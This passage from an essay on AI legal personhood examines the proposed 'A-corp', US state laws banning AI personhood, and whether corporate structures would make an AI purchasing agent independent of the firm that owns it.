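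Supporters can point out that a firm could already put its agent in an ordinary subsidiary that holds $5,000. The A-corp would at least make the owners' names public. It therefore seems better than an anonymous subsidiary, but not better than a fully liable firm unless lawmakers also require enough capital or insurance.

*Tool or Colleague?* raises a different objection, arguing that people see a mind behind a chatbot's output because the output surprises them, and then treat that impression as a reason for legal personhood. It quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that we cannot treat something "as both a tool and a colleague". This objection counts against claims that AI deserves personhood because of its own qualities. The A-corp proposal makes no such claim, and its supporters could accept that the agents are tools.

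### Laws that rule out personhood

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) was the first such law, and it denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, objects, and parts of the natural environment. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which took effect in May 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things.

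By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had considered or passed such laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). It lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah as having enacted them, and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives had passed a bill 94 to 2. But Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, so the state's law only defines the word "person". Sources also conflict on Tennessee. The Regulatory Review listed its bill as pending in June, while AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it.

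Supporters of these laws share Ehrett's worry. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers and legal experts are concerned that companies could use AI personhood to evade responsibility. Liebman objects that the laws follow no consistent idea of what a person is. The sponsor of Utah's bill said it equated personhood with being human, "and that's it", yet companies are still legal persons in Utah. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature because research on AI is still developing.

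The laws may also be narrower than they look. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of another kind of person, but it is unclear whether a single right would count. If it would, a ban on cruelty to robots might break Utah's rule, though on Kurki's view it would not.

It is also unclear whether Idaho's law would block an A-corp. The law preserves the status of companies and other business entities that the state recognised before July 2022, but an A-corp would be a new type. On the other hand, the legal person would be the company, not the AI that ran it. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that the ban already conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

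Neither law prohibits running an agent unsupervised, so a firm in Idaho can still let its purchasing agent work all night.

### Would personhood make an agent more independent?

The A-corp is a useful test because it would have legal personhood and human owners. Suppose the firm sets up an A-corp, gives it $20,000 and puts the purchasing agent in charge.

| Question | The purchasing agent now | The same agent running an A-corp |
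|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money it spends? | The firm | The A-corp |
| Who owes the supplier? | The firm | The A-corp |
| Who can sue over missing paper? | The firm | The A-corp |
| Who set the agent's goal? | The firm | The firm |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The firm, by switching the agent off | The firm, by winding up the A-corp |

The first three answers change, but the legal powers they concern would belong to the A-corp. The agent would use those powers as a company director does, and it still could not own anything itself. Removing the $500 limit as well would give the agent more freedom of action, but the firm could do that today without setting up a company.

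The agent would gain no meaningful independence from the firm's power. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges in a footnote that owners who disliked how an agent was using an A-corp's assets might take them all as dividends and wind up the A-corp. It suggests that owners of a successful A-corp might prefer to let the agents spend some of the assets on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary. But the agents would receive this salary only as long as the owners chose to pay it, much as a slave kept his fund only as long as his master allowed.

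The owners would face some new limits. If they took the A-corp's assets to avoid paying a supplier, the supplier might be able to recover the money in court. But that rule would protect the supplier, and once the debts were paid, nothing in the proposal would stop the owners from closing the company if they lost interest in it.

Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern to use American company law to put an autonomous system in control of a company that has no members. The company would then have no owner who could wind it up, although a state legislature could change the law that made it possible. According to Brensing, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki objects that such companies would help people evade responsibility and carry on illegal business. The danger arises because no human owner could stop the system, which is also what would make it more independent.

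Bayern's company and the A-corp would both be legal persons, so personhood cannot explain why one would be more independent than the other. They differ in whether somebody owns the company and can close it. A legislature could also give an A-corp the right not to be closed without good reason, which would make it more independent, but an ordinary company has no such right against its shareholders. A Roman slave who bought his freedom could then own property and was no longer someone else's property. An A-corp would give the purchasing agent control of a company that could own property, but the firm would still own that company.
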